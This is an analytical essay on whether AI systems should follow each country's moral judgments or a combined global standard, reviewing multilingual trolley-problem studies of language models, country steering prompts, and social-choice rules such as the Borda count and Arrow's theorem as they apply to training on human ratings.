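Strict impartiality conflicts with duties that many traditions treat as binding. More than two thousand years ago in China, the followers of Mozi argued for equal concern for everyone, and the Confucian philosopher Mencius replied that this amounted to denying one's own father. Under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, people have a duty to support parents who are in need. An AI system that told every user to treat their mother like a stranger would contradict these traditions and most people's ordinary morality.

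The 2018 ratings suggest a way to reduce the conflict. Participants rated the woman in the dilemma lower as a friend (5.05 against 6.10) and as a spouse (4.90 against 6.09) when she helped strangers than when she helped her relative. They did not think her less moral, and they thought she would make a better president. They apparently wanted impartiality from people in public office and loyalty from people close to them. Across four studies, Everett and colleagues found a clear preference for loyalty in close relationships but not in political leaders.

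A universal standard could follow that division. It could forbid a hospital's AI system from moving an administrator's cousin up the waiting list but let a chatbot advise a user to pay her brother's rent, because the user has a duty to her brother that the hospital does not have to the cousin. A utilitarian might object that the children a malaria charity could save need the money more, whoever gives the advice. This argument is serious, and the chatbot could tell the user about it, but it does not justify imposing strict impartiality on people whose traditions reject it.

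The division is harder to apply to preference for compatriots. About 40% of voters in the pandemic study preferred leaders who would keep medicine or equipment for their own citizens, and some people regard that as a public official's duty rather than favouritism. A minimum standard could require a hospital to give emergency treatment to a foreigner who collapses at its door. A worldwide rule on whether a country short of medicine must share it would be much harder to justify.

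## Could a system follow each country's own judgments?

A minimum standard leaves many questions open, such as who gets the last dose of a drug and how much a user owes her brother. A developer could settle them by giving each country the answers its own people favour. Good arguments support doing this in some uses. But current models give inaccurate estimates of what people in most countries think, and prompting them in the local language hardly helps.

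### The case for local standards

Much of the case for following each country's judgments is based on self-government. People who live under a rule should have a say in it, and for most people a country is the largest body in which they have one. If one parliament decides that hospitals must treat visitors on the same terms as residents and another decides the opposite, a hospital's AI system that ignored either decision would transfer it from voters to a foreign company. Self-government is a strong reason to follow laws and public health rules, but a weaker reason to follow survey results, because people answering a survey are not deciding what the rule will be.

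Respect for tradition is a separate reason to follow each country's judgments. It applies mainly to questions about impartial aid, because most traditions have teachings about parents but few have any about runaway trolleys. If millions of people consult a system that treats their sense of family duty as a bias, the system could slowly wear down a way of life that none of them chose to give up.

Knowing local standards might also make a system more useful, but it can describe those standards without adopting them. For example, a woman in Hanoi who asks whether to help a stranger before a cousin will have to live with her relatives' reaction, so she needs to know what they are likely to think.

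### How often the answer would change

Countries can differ considerably in their judgments and still have the same majority view. In Ahlenius and Tännsjö's survey, Americans were much more willing than Chinese respondents to accept a sacrifice, but majorities in both countries would act in Switch and refuse in Footbridge. A system that followed each country's majority would therefore give the same answer in both countries for each case, as a system with a single standard might.

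A system that followed each country's majority would give different answers only where majorities differ, which tends to happen when opinion is close to evenly split. Worldwide, people are about evenly split on Footbridge. If 52% of people in one country and 48% in its neighbour approved of killing the man, the system would give the two countries opposite verdicts, although their opinions barely differ. A slightly different sample or translation could reverse either verdict. Following local majorities on Footbridge would therefore require much better surveys than anyone has run.

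### Four ways to make a system local

Steering a model means changing its answers by telling or training it to take a given group's point of view. The simplest method is just to answer in the user's language, in the hope that the model has absorbed local values from texts in that language. A developer can also tell the model which country the user is from, instruct it to answer as a person from that country would, or train it on local data.

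*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) points out problems with two of these methods. A user's language is an unreliable guide to their values, because countries with quite different values share Arabic, English or Spanish, and many people have to write in English at work without holding American values. Training on local data, as in a Swedish version of GPT and a Japanese government project, can help, but few can afford it.

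### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) presents MultiTP, the largest test of whether models' answers match people's across languages. The researchers wrote 460 versions of the Moral Machine website's driverless-car dilemma and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They gave these to 19 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, and compared the results with the site's roughly 40 million human responses. Because newer models often refuse to choose between lives, each prompt ended with the start of an answer for the model to complete.

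The team summarized each model's choices as six numbers between 0 and 1. These are the shares of cases in which it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. If *h*ᵢ is the human figure for one of these preferences and *m*ᵢ is the model's, the misalignment score is

MIS = √ Σ (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)².

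The measure runs from 0, a perfect match, to √6 ≈ 2.45. The human data are grouped by country and the model data by language, so for countries with several languages the team averaged the scores, giving more weight to languages with more speakers. They admit this is rough, since Google Translate, for example, does not distinguish Mexican from European Spanish.

Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had an overall score below 0.6. A score of 0.6 means a gap of about 0.245 on each preference if the gaps are equal. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it nearly always took the same side. For instance, it always spared humans over pets, whereas people sometimes spared the pets.

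That result shows a weakness in the score, for which lower is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in some country make the six choices above in 80%, 75%, 55%, 75%, 60% and 65% of cases. A model that always sides with the majority scores 0.81, while one that flips a coin every time scores 0.50. Only three real models scored below 0.6. The score is therefore better suited to judging a model that simulates a crowd than one that helps a hospital follow local opinion. Jin and colleagues say that the human data describe what people chose and do not prescribe how a system should act.

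Less widely spoken languages did not generally get worse scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. But its choices did not vary between languages the way people's choices vary between countries. When the team grouped languages by the model's preferences, English was in the same cluster as Chinese and Finnish, and Hungarian was in the same cluster as Kazakh and Uyghur. In the human data, the United States and China belong to different clusters, and so do Hungary and Kazakhstan. Some of the variation may just reflect how the prompt was worded. When the team paraphrased the prompt five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 76% of cases.

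### What a change of language does

If a model asked in Hindi judged as Hindi speakers do, it should match them about as well as it matches English speakers when asked in English. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested this with 13 models whose weights anyone can download. One of their four datasets contains moral judgments that speakers of six languages made in their own language. The models' agreement with these judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On another dataset, labelled by Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

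The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. The team had a second model classify the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B gave for its answers. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in five of the six languages. Hindi was the exception, with more appeals to duty. That could reflect local morality, but Qwen's explanations in Hindi were also shorter, and a model that understands Hindi poorly would match Hindi speakers poorly whatever its values. The low scores are good evidence that using a country's language doesn't make a model give that country's judgments, but they are weaker evidence about why.

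In these tests, models read the dilemma and reasoned about it in the same language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two steps by having nine models reason in both English and Chinese about dilemmas written in each language. The dilemmas were everyday conflicts. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

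On 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum, switching the language of the dilemma changed the share of people a model blamed by 3.5 percentage points on average, while switching the language the model reasoned in changed that share by 7.2 points. The figures for 1,048 Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. Translating users' questions into English before the model reasons about them could therefore change its verdicts.

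Models were generally more lenient in Chinese, but they do not seem to have been following a local standard. All 13 models in the wider study already blamed people less often than the Chinese annotators did, so extra leniency took them further from Chinese opinion. The models also kept roughly the same moral priorities in both languages. Their reasoning in Chinese was only about a quarter as long, so they may have been more lenient because they reasoned less. The study covers two languages and no life-and-death cases, but it shows that a bilingual user can get a different verdict, without warning, by switching languages.

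Direct questions may hide some differences. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six leading models in nine languages about acts such as bribery and tax evasion, which people may judge less harshly where the state itself is corrupt. Answers varied more between languages than they did for ordinary private dilemmas when the question only hinted at the institutional problem, but not when it described the problem outright. However, the difference between the explicit and vague questions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086), and the answers correlated with the quality of countries' institutions only when Powdthavee left out Chinese. The idea that a language reflects its speakers' experience of government is plausible but not yet well supported.

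### Models against national surveys

Surveys of whole populations measure local opinion better than the answers of the Moral Machine's visitors do. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times in the languages each country's interviewers had used, then compared its average answers with the national averages.

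GPT-4o mini's answers varied by language, but they were closest to public opinion in rich Western countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than public opinion does. Its answers on tax cheating and bribery were almost equally disapproving in every language, and more disapproving than people's. On abortion, divorce and euthanasia, its answers clustered around values typical of the West. On political violence, they varied more between countries than people's answers do. Because the errors differ by subject, a developer can't correct them by shifting every answer by the same amount in the same direction.

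A model's country of origin does not predict its values either. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on cultural dimensions. When no country was mentioned, five of the eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were closest to the United States. DeepSeek's models were further from China than any of the other models were.

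A model that gives Western answers itself might still predict other people's answers accurately. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the fullest public account of the method, reports that the human answers came from 90,802 people. The models, which included GPT-4o, overestimated how strongly people hold these values in countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. When the team surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries in local languages and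 questioned the models in those languages too, the models still underestimated how strongly non-Western populations hold these values.

Some of the apparent error could come from the human data. Participants answered online, and if people in some countries choose higher numbers regardless of the statement, a model that correctly predicts their values will seem to underestimate them. But to explain the whole pattern, these differences in scale use would have to be large and closely follow the divide between Western and other countries. The team also found the same pattern with a different questionnaire in 63 countries.

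Language models capture some of the moral differences between countries. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings of how acceptable various acts are in different countries had a clearly positive correlation with survey results, while many older or smaller models had correlations near zero or below. But a model can achieve part of such a correlation by giving low ratings to acts that most people condemn everywhere, without capturing how any two countries differ.

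### Steering by country

Telling a model which country to represent works better than relying on language. Tao and colleagues asked five versions of GPT ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. They used the answers to place each model on a standard two-dimensional map of national values, alongside 107 countries and territories. They then repeated the questions, telling the model to answer as an average person born and living in each place.

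Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country reduced the average distance between its position and that country's from 2.42 to 1.57. The instruction brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries and GPT-4 Turbo closer to 81%. GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. The instruction may have led GPT-4o to exaggerate supposed national traits.

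Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models with downloadable weights. Naming the country reduced the average distance for all five, from a range of 2.2–3.2 to 1.0–2.0. The team also used software to rewrite the instruction repeatedly, keeping the changes that brought the model closest to one set of countries, and then tested the result on other countries. The best version did better than the plain instruction for four of the five models, but the match was still poor for some countries.

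Even newer models' answers depend heavily on how the instruction is phrased. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They first used the local language alone, then added one of three lines: "I am from" the country, "Answer as if you are from" it, or a question about how someone from there would answer. The table shows what share of the gap between the model's ordinary English answer and public opinion each version closed. A negative figure means the gap grew.

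| Model | Local language only | User states country | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

No model could have reached 100%, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the whole spread of answers in a country. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a model that correctly gives the majority's answer is still 0.4 away on the team's scale from 0 to 1. Even the best figures therefore look poor partly because people within a country disagree. Comparing the columns is more informative. For three of the four models, asking for a prediction was the most accurate method, and it doesn't require the model to adopt the local view.

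The gains were largest for countries that differ most from the English-speaking world, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for subjects such as religion and gender roles. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States, and for questions about trust in institutions. The team also tested three models built for particular languages. When predicting local answers, an Arabic model slightly widened the gap, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini narrowed it. Hindi and Russian models narrowed it a little, but less than GPT-5.4 did. This is weak evidence against training on local data, because at least two of the three models are very small, and a large one trained the same way might do much better.

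All of these measurements may be less reliable than they look. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A model could appear to shift from one country's opinions to another's because someone reversed the order of the options.

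Khan and colleagues also found that even optimized prompts produced erratic patterns of answers unlike those of people. This can be true even though the rewritten instructions succeeded, because the map reduces ten answers to two numbers, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model can be close to Jordan on the map and still get several of the questions wrong.

They also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some dimensions did not predict its closeness on others. A model that has learned to answer like a Jordanian about God may therefore not answer like one about pushing a man off a bridge. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants local answers about sacrifice, because none of the steering studies included Footbridge or a question about dividing $1,000 between a friend and a stranger.

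### Whose standard counts as local?

Better models may predict each country's opinions accurately. Even if the predictions were perfect, it would sometimes be unclear whose opinion a system should follow, or whether it should follow that opinion at all.

Every country contains people whose views differ from the majority's. The Yali, who hardly ever accept a sacrifice, live in Indonesia, and an Indonesian average would reflect almost nothing of their views. If a system follows Indonesia rather than the world out of respect for self-government, the Yali could ask for the same treatment within Indonesia. A minority may also be harmed by the majority's preference, as the old would be if the majority wanted younger patients to get ventilators first. Matching local views more closely can also weaken people's protection. Eren and colleagues cite research by Zhou and colleagues in which models less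 aligned with Western populations were more likely to produce answers that conflict with human rights principles. Local standards therefore need a universal minimum that they cannot override.

Migrants belong to more than one country. Suppose a nurse born in Vietnam works in Oslo and asks a question in Vietnamese. A system that goes by language would apply Vietnamese judgments, and one that goes by location would apply Norwegian ones. If she is asking which patient to treat first, Norwegian rules should apply whatever language she uses, because her patients live under them. If she is asking whether to send her savings to her brother, neither country's average judgment has any authority over her. The money survey suggests that people keep some of their attitudes when they move, but it can't show which ones she kept.

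The same goes for a user who has never left home but disagrees with her neighbours. Country accounted for 8.4% of the variance in universalism, so knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing her score by only about 4%, since √(1 − 0.084) ≈ 0.96. For instrumental harm, the reduction would probably be smaller still. China came last in the survey, but a Chinese user who believes in treating strangers and friends alike isn't mistaken about her own values. A system that steered her towards the national average would be stereotyping her, even if the aim was to respect her culture. If she wants to know what her relatives will think, the system can predict that and leave the decision to her.

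Local standards fail most clearly when the victims live in another country. For example, the operator of a dam that is about to burst might ask an AI system whether to release water across a border, which would drown a village but save a larger town at home. If the system follows opinion in one country, the people at risk in the other have no say in whether they die. The argument from self-government was that people should have a say in the rules they live under, and that applies to both populations here. Only a standard that both countries could accept, such as a river treaty, would satisfy it.

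A government may also demand its own standard, which may differ from its people's. Powdthavee cites a study by Pan and Xu that found politically motivated moderation in Chinese models on subjects such as corruption and civil disobedience. Another cited study, by Haslett and colleagues, found that even Chinese-made models answer moral questions in Mandarin more like Western populations than like Chinese ones. If both are right, a user in China may get political answers that follow her government and moral answers that are closer to Western views, with neither reflecting what her fellow citizens think.

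The weight such a demand deserves depends on who makes it and what it covers. When an elected government sets triage rules for its hospitals, a company has good reason to follow them, even if it would have written different ones. A government that voters can't remove has a weaker claim to speak for them, though a hospital may have to obey its laws anyway. No government's approval would justify ranking patients by ethnicity. The right to make rules for hospitals also doesn't include a right to decide what a chatbot tells a citizen who asks privately whether those rules are just.

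## Could the world's judgments be combined into one standard?

Local standards cannot settle a decision that affects people in several countries, such as one about a dam near a border. A developer could instead combine everyone's judgments into one standard and use it everywhere, which would give every country some influence on the result. But there are many ways to combine the same judgments, and they can lead to opposite verdicts.

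### One small world and five rules

Suppose the world consists of three countries, with these invented figures:

| Country | Population | Accept the sacrifice in Switch | Accept it in Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 68% | 33% |
| B | 30 million | 90% | 60% |
| C | 10 million | 85% | 60% |

If each country counts equally, average acceptance is 81% in Switch and 51% in Footbridge, the same averages that Awad and colleagues found across 42 real countries. If each person counts equally, the averages are 76% and 44%.

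The developer can let the system make the sacrifice in neither case, in Switch only, or in both. Assume that everyone who accepts pushing the man also accepts diverting the trolley, and that people rate the three standards from 0 to 10 as follows:

| People who accept | Rating of "neither" | Rating of "Switch only" | Rating of "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sacrifice | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch only | 8 | 10 | 2 |
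| Both sacrifices | 4 | 7 | 10 |

People who reject both sacrifices feel most strongly, perhaps because they regard either one as murder. In country A, 32% of people accept neither sacrifice, 35% accept Switch only and 33% accept both, so the country's average rating of "Switch only" is 0.32 × 1 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.33 × 7 = 6.13. The other averages follow in the same way:

| Country | "Neither" | "Switch only" | "Both" |
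|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.32 | 6.13 | 4.00 |
| B | 5.80 | 7.30 | 6.60 |
| C | 5.90 | 6.85 | 6.50 |

The simplest rule is to average the ratings. "Switch only" has the highest average when each country counts equally (6.76, against 6.34 for "neither"), but country A is so large that "neither" comes out ahead when each person counts equally (6.72 against 6.55).

A majority vote on each case ignores how strongly people feel. If countries count equally, majorities accept the sacrifice in both Switch and Footbridge. If people count equally, a majority still accepts it in Switch, but a majority rejects it in Footbridge.

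The Borda count gives a standard two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each person who ranks it second. If countries count equally, "switch only" gets 130 points per 100 people, "both" gets 102 and "neither" gets 68. Although 51% rank "both" first, "switch only" wins because nobody ranks it last. It also wins if people, rather than countries, count equally.

Maximin selects the standard whose lowest group rating is highest. That standard is "Switch only" if the groups are countries, with a lowest rating of 6.13, but "neither" if the groups are the three bodies of opinion, with a lowest rating of 4. Because the result depends on the grouping, someone has to decide what counts as a group.

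Countries could also bargain. The mathematician John Nash's solution is to choose the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. This favours even gains, since 2 × 2 is 4 but 3 × 1 is only 3. Suppose each country rates having no shared standard at 5. Country A would then reject "both", and "Switch only" would win with a product of 1.13 × 2.30 × 1.85 ≈ 4.8, compared with 2.32 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 1.7 for "neither". If bargaining power depends on population, with each gain raised to the power of the country's share of the world's people, "neither" wins narrowly. A country that can easily do without the system also has an advantage. If A rated having no deal at 6.2, it would refuse "Switch only" as well, leaving "neither" as the only possible standard.

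| Rule | Countries count equally | People count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Switch only | Neither |
| Majority vote on each case | Both | Switch only |
| Borda count | Switch only | Switch only |
| Maximin across countries | Switch only | Switch only |
| Maximin across bodies of opinion | Neither | Neither |
| Bargaining between countries | Switch only | Neither |

A "moral parliament" is a looser kind of bargaining. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credibility, and they negotiate over many questions at once. If seats go to opinions instead, with countries counted equally, 51 of 100 delegates favour "both" and could pass it alone. But the other 49 could offer them votes on another question, such as whether hospitals must treat foreign visitors like residents.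 If two of the 51 accepted, the parliament would forbid pushing the man. A minority that cares intensely about one question can protect itself this way, though the outcome depends on which other questions are on the agenda.

An average of 51% on Footbridge is therefore a weak basis for a common standard. In the example, there is a majority only if a person in country C counts six times as much as a person in country A. The real figure also gives every country equal weight, regardless of population. It comes from volunteers on a website, so the average from a representative sample could easily be below 50%.

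### What ordinary training does with disagreement

Developers already combine people's judgments when they train models on human ratings, usually without consciously choosing a rule for combining them. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a hidden ballot.

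Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the hidden ballot is a Borda count. The reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the share of comparisons it wins against other answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. The scores fit the data best when each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted share, so answers with higher scores must also have higher Borda counts.

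The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models score all answers with the same set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that this can lead a reward model to score the worse of two answers higher, even when every rater agrees which is better.

Minorities can lose badly under the Borda count because it doesn't measure how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20% each gain 20, the average user gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour answers without the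 information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that always favouring whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

The Borda count can also protect a minority. In the three-country example, it gives people who reject both sacrifices a compromise, whereas a majority vote would give them the outcome they like least. Halpern and colleagues note that the method favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics find bland.

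Small technical choices can remove this protection. Many developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair of answers to a single majority label. Training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so "both" comes first because it beats each of the other standards by 51 to 49. Adding a near-duplicate answer can have the same effect. Suppose the raters also see a clumsier wording of "both", which everyone ranks just below the original. The original wins every comparison with the clumsier version, which raises its average share of wins to 67%, ahead of 60% for "Switch only", even though nobody's moral views have changed.

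Raters can exploit the rule too. Of every 100 people, 51 prefer "both". If 30 of them pretended to like "Switch only" least, "both" would win by 102 points to 100. If all 51 did so, the winner would be "neither", the option they actually like least.

How much a minority loses also depends on how strongly developers push a model towards the top-scoring answer. A model can instead choose between answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this has, on average, the same effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following her choice. Minorities then get their way some of the time, a chance they lose if the model always gives the top-scoring answer.

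### A voting system for driverless cars

The best-known attempt to build a combined moral standard is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). It used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to estimate how much weight each visitor gave to 23 features of a crash, such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. It then averaged the weights across visitors. A car facing an unavoidable crash would use the average weights to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

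The team proved that, under their model, most common voting rules would select the same winner, so a developer need not choose between them. This seems to conflict with the three-country example, where the rules select different winners. The results differ because the model represents the whole population with a single set of average weights plus random variation. The choice of rule hardly matters when all disagreement is random variation around one shared opinion.

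The averaged model agreed with a Borda count across the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These figures test the averaging, but not whether the individual models accurately represented the visitors' views. The team thought that about 14 choices per visitor might be too few to learn those views accurately.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what such averaging does to a minority. It considers two groups, each united in its views. By its formulas, a minority of 30% would get its way in about 26% of disputes if the groups disagreed on half of all cases, but in only about 13% if they disagreed on five cases in six. The minority would still do better than under a majority vote, where it would lose every dispute. But if both groups misreport their views to gain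 influence, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome.

Other critics, including LaCroix, objected to using the data as a moral standard at all. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that Noothigattu and colleagues called their system's decisions "credible", which is not the same as ethical. Noothigattu's team intended the car to use the vote only if every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law did not settle what to do.

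A later project applied the same approach on a much smaller scale, to help a Pittsburgh charity decide which organizations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom made up to 100 choices. Models built from those choices predicted the voters' decisions with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the subject and had to live with the results, so their vote had a much better claim to legitimacy than a vote by anonymous visitors to a website.

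### Larger and more varied electorates

Datasets of human ratings now include people from many countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they came from 75 countries, and each wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then talked with language models, often about contested moral and political questions, and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links every rating to a profile of the rater, so researchers can try different ways of weighting people. But it averages 20 people per country, and only 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English.

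*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that covers fewer countries in much more depth. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people split on the same question.

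The team also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, preferences centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people leaned in each direction. The 21 language models the team tested varied much less. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, but some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

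This uniformity is a problem for any voting rule, because raters cannot choose an answer that nobody shows them. When models generated four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method for Community Alignment, so its raters had a better range of answers to choose from than raters for most datasets. But neither dataset is a survey of sacrificial dilemmas, and Community Alignment includes no country in Africa or East Asia.

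Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules for combining people's preferences, using data from Community Alignment and Moral Machine, among others. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated how well each rule would serve that person. On Community Alignment, averaging preferences, ordinary training and following a randomly chosen person each left some annotators worse off than they would be with a model that chose its answers at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone could prevent this, but raising the minimum lowered average welfare. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with those of almost everyone else.

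### Impossibility theorems

Every rule for combining rankings has serious flaws. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule can meet all four of a set of modest conditions. The first is that the rule produces a consistent group ranking from whatever rankings people submit. The second is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too. The third is that no single person's ranking always decides the result. The fourth is that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

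The Borda count fails the last condition. When each country counts equally, "Switch only" beats "both" by 130 points to 102. If the developer removes "neither" from the ballot, "both" wins by 51 votes to 49, although nobody has changed their mind and "neither" was in last place.

Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, so a combined standard need not be arbitrary. These conditions hold for "neither", "Switch only" and "both" in the example, and may roughly hold for many questions about how much harm to allow.

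A developer can also avoid the theorem by averaging ratings, since it applies only to rankings. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group weighs risks consistently, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, however, and averaging requires comparing how strongly different people feel. If they answer in different languages, translation errors could determine the result.

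Dishonest voting is harder to prevent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people may have any preferences over three or more outcomes, the only kind of rule that respects unanimous wishes and never rewards lying is to pick a person at random and do what she wants. In a world evenly split on Footbridge, a system following this rule would push the man about half the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when preferences have a simpler structure, more rules can resist lying, including a separate majority vote on each question.

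### Verdicts that contradict one another

Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a hospital could give a scarce drug first to the youngest patients, the sickest, or those who have waited longest. A third of the public ranks these options youngest, sickest, longest-waiting; a third ranks them sickest, longest-waiting, youngest; and a third ranks them longest-waiting, youngest, sickest. Two-thirds then prefer the youngest to the sickest, two-thirds prefer the sickest to the longest-waiting, and two-thirds prefer the longest-waiting to the youngest. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two-thirds of the public would prefer a particular alternative.

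Halpern and colleagues describe a solution called a maximal lottery, which here would give each option a one-in-three chance. The lottery treats the three opinions fairly, but if the system drew lots for every patient, two people in the same condition could get different treatment for no medical reason. The hospital could avoid this by drawing once and keeping the rule for a year.

Majority views on the reasons for a verdict can also conflict with the majority verdict. People could be asked whether the death in Loop is only a side effect, and whether causing a death as a side effect is acceptable when it saves more people. If a third say yes to both, a third only to the first and a third only to the second, each statement has a two-thirds majority. But only a third accept both, so if nobody has any other reason to divert the trolley, two-thirds will oppose diverting it. A system that followed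 the majority on both statements and on the verdict would accept the argument for diverting the trolley but refuse to divert it.

A developer can avoid this contradiction by combining only verdicts or only principles. Combining verdicts keeps the system closer to what people want it to do. Combining principles makes its decisions easier to explain and to extend to new cases, but most people may reject some of the results.

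### Who chooses the rule?

Whoever picks the rule and the weights can strongly influence the outcome. An engineer who wanted the system to push the man could choose a majority vote with countries counting equally, while one who wanted it to refuse even in Switch could average ratings with people counting equally. Both could truthfully say they had followed world opinion. Putting the choice of rule to a vote doesn't solve this, because that vote needs a rule too.

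Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights and floors concentrates power, but reply that companies already set the weights in ordinary training when they choose whom to hire to rate answers. An explicit rule at least lets outsiders see the choice and object to it. This is a good argument for openness, but it does not give an AI company the authority to make that choice.

The engineer would have less power over the result if she committed to a rule before seeing what it produces and published the results under several others. In the example, "both" wins in only one of the table's twelve entries, so a developer would have little basis for claiming that the world's judgments support pushing the man. The choice between "neither" and "Switch only" depends more on the rule, and the engineer would have to defend it with moral arguments.

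### Voting on a right not to be sacrificed

If countries counted equally, 51% of the vote would be enough to let the system push the man off the bridge, which a right not to be sacrificed is meant to prevent. Maximin and welfare floors don't solve this problem, because they protect people whose opinions lose. In the three-country example, the worst-off group is the one that most dislikes the standard, and the calculation leaves out the man on the bridge.

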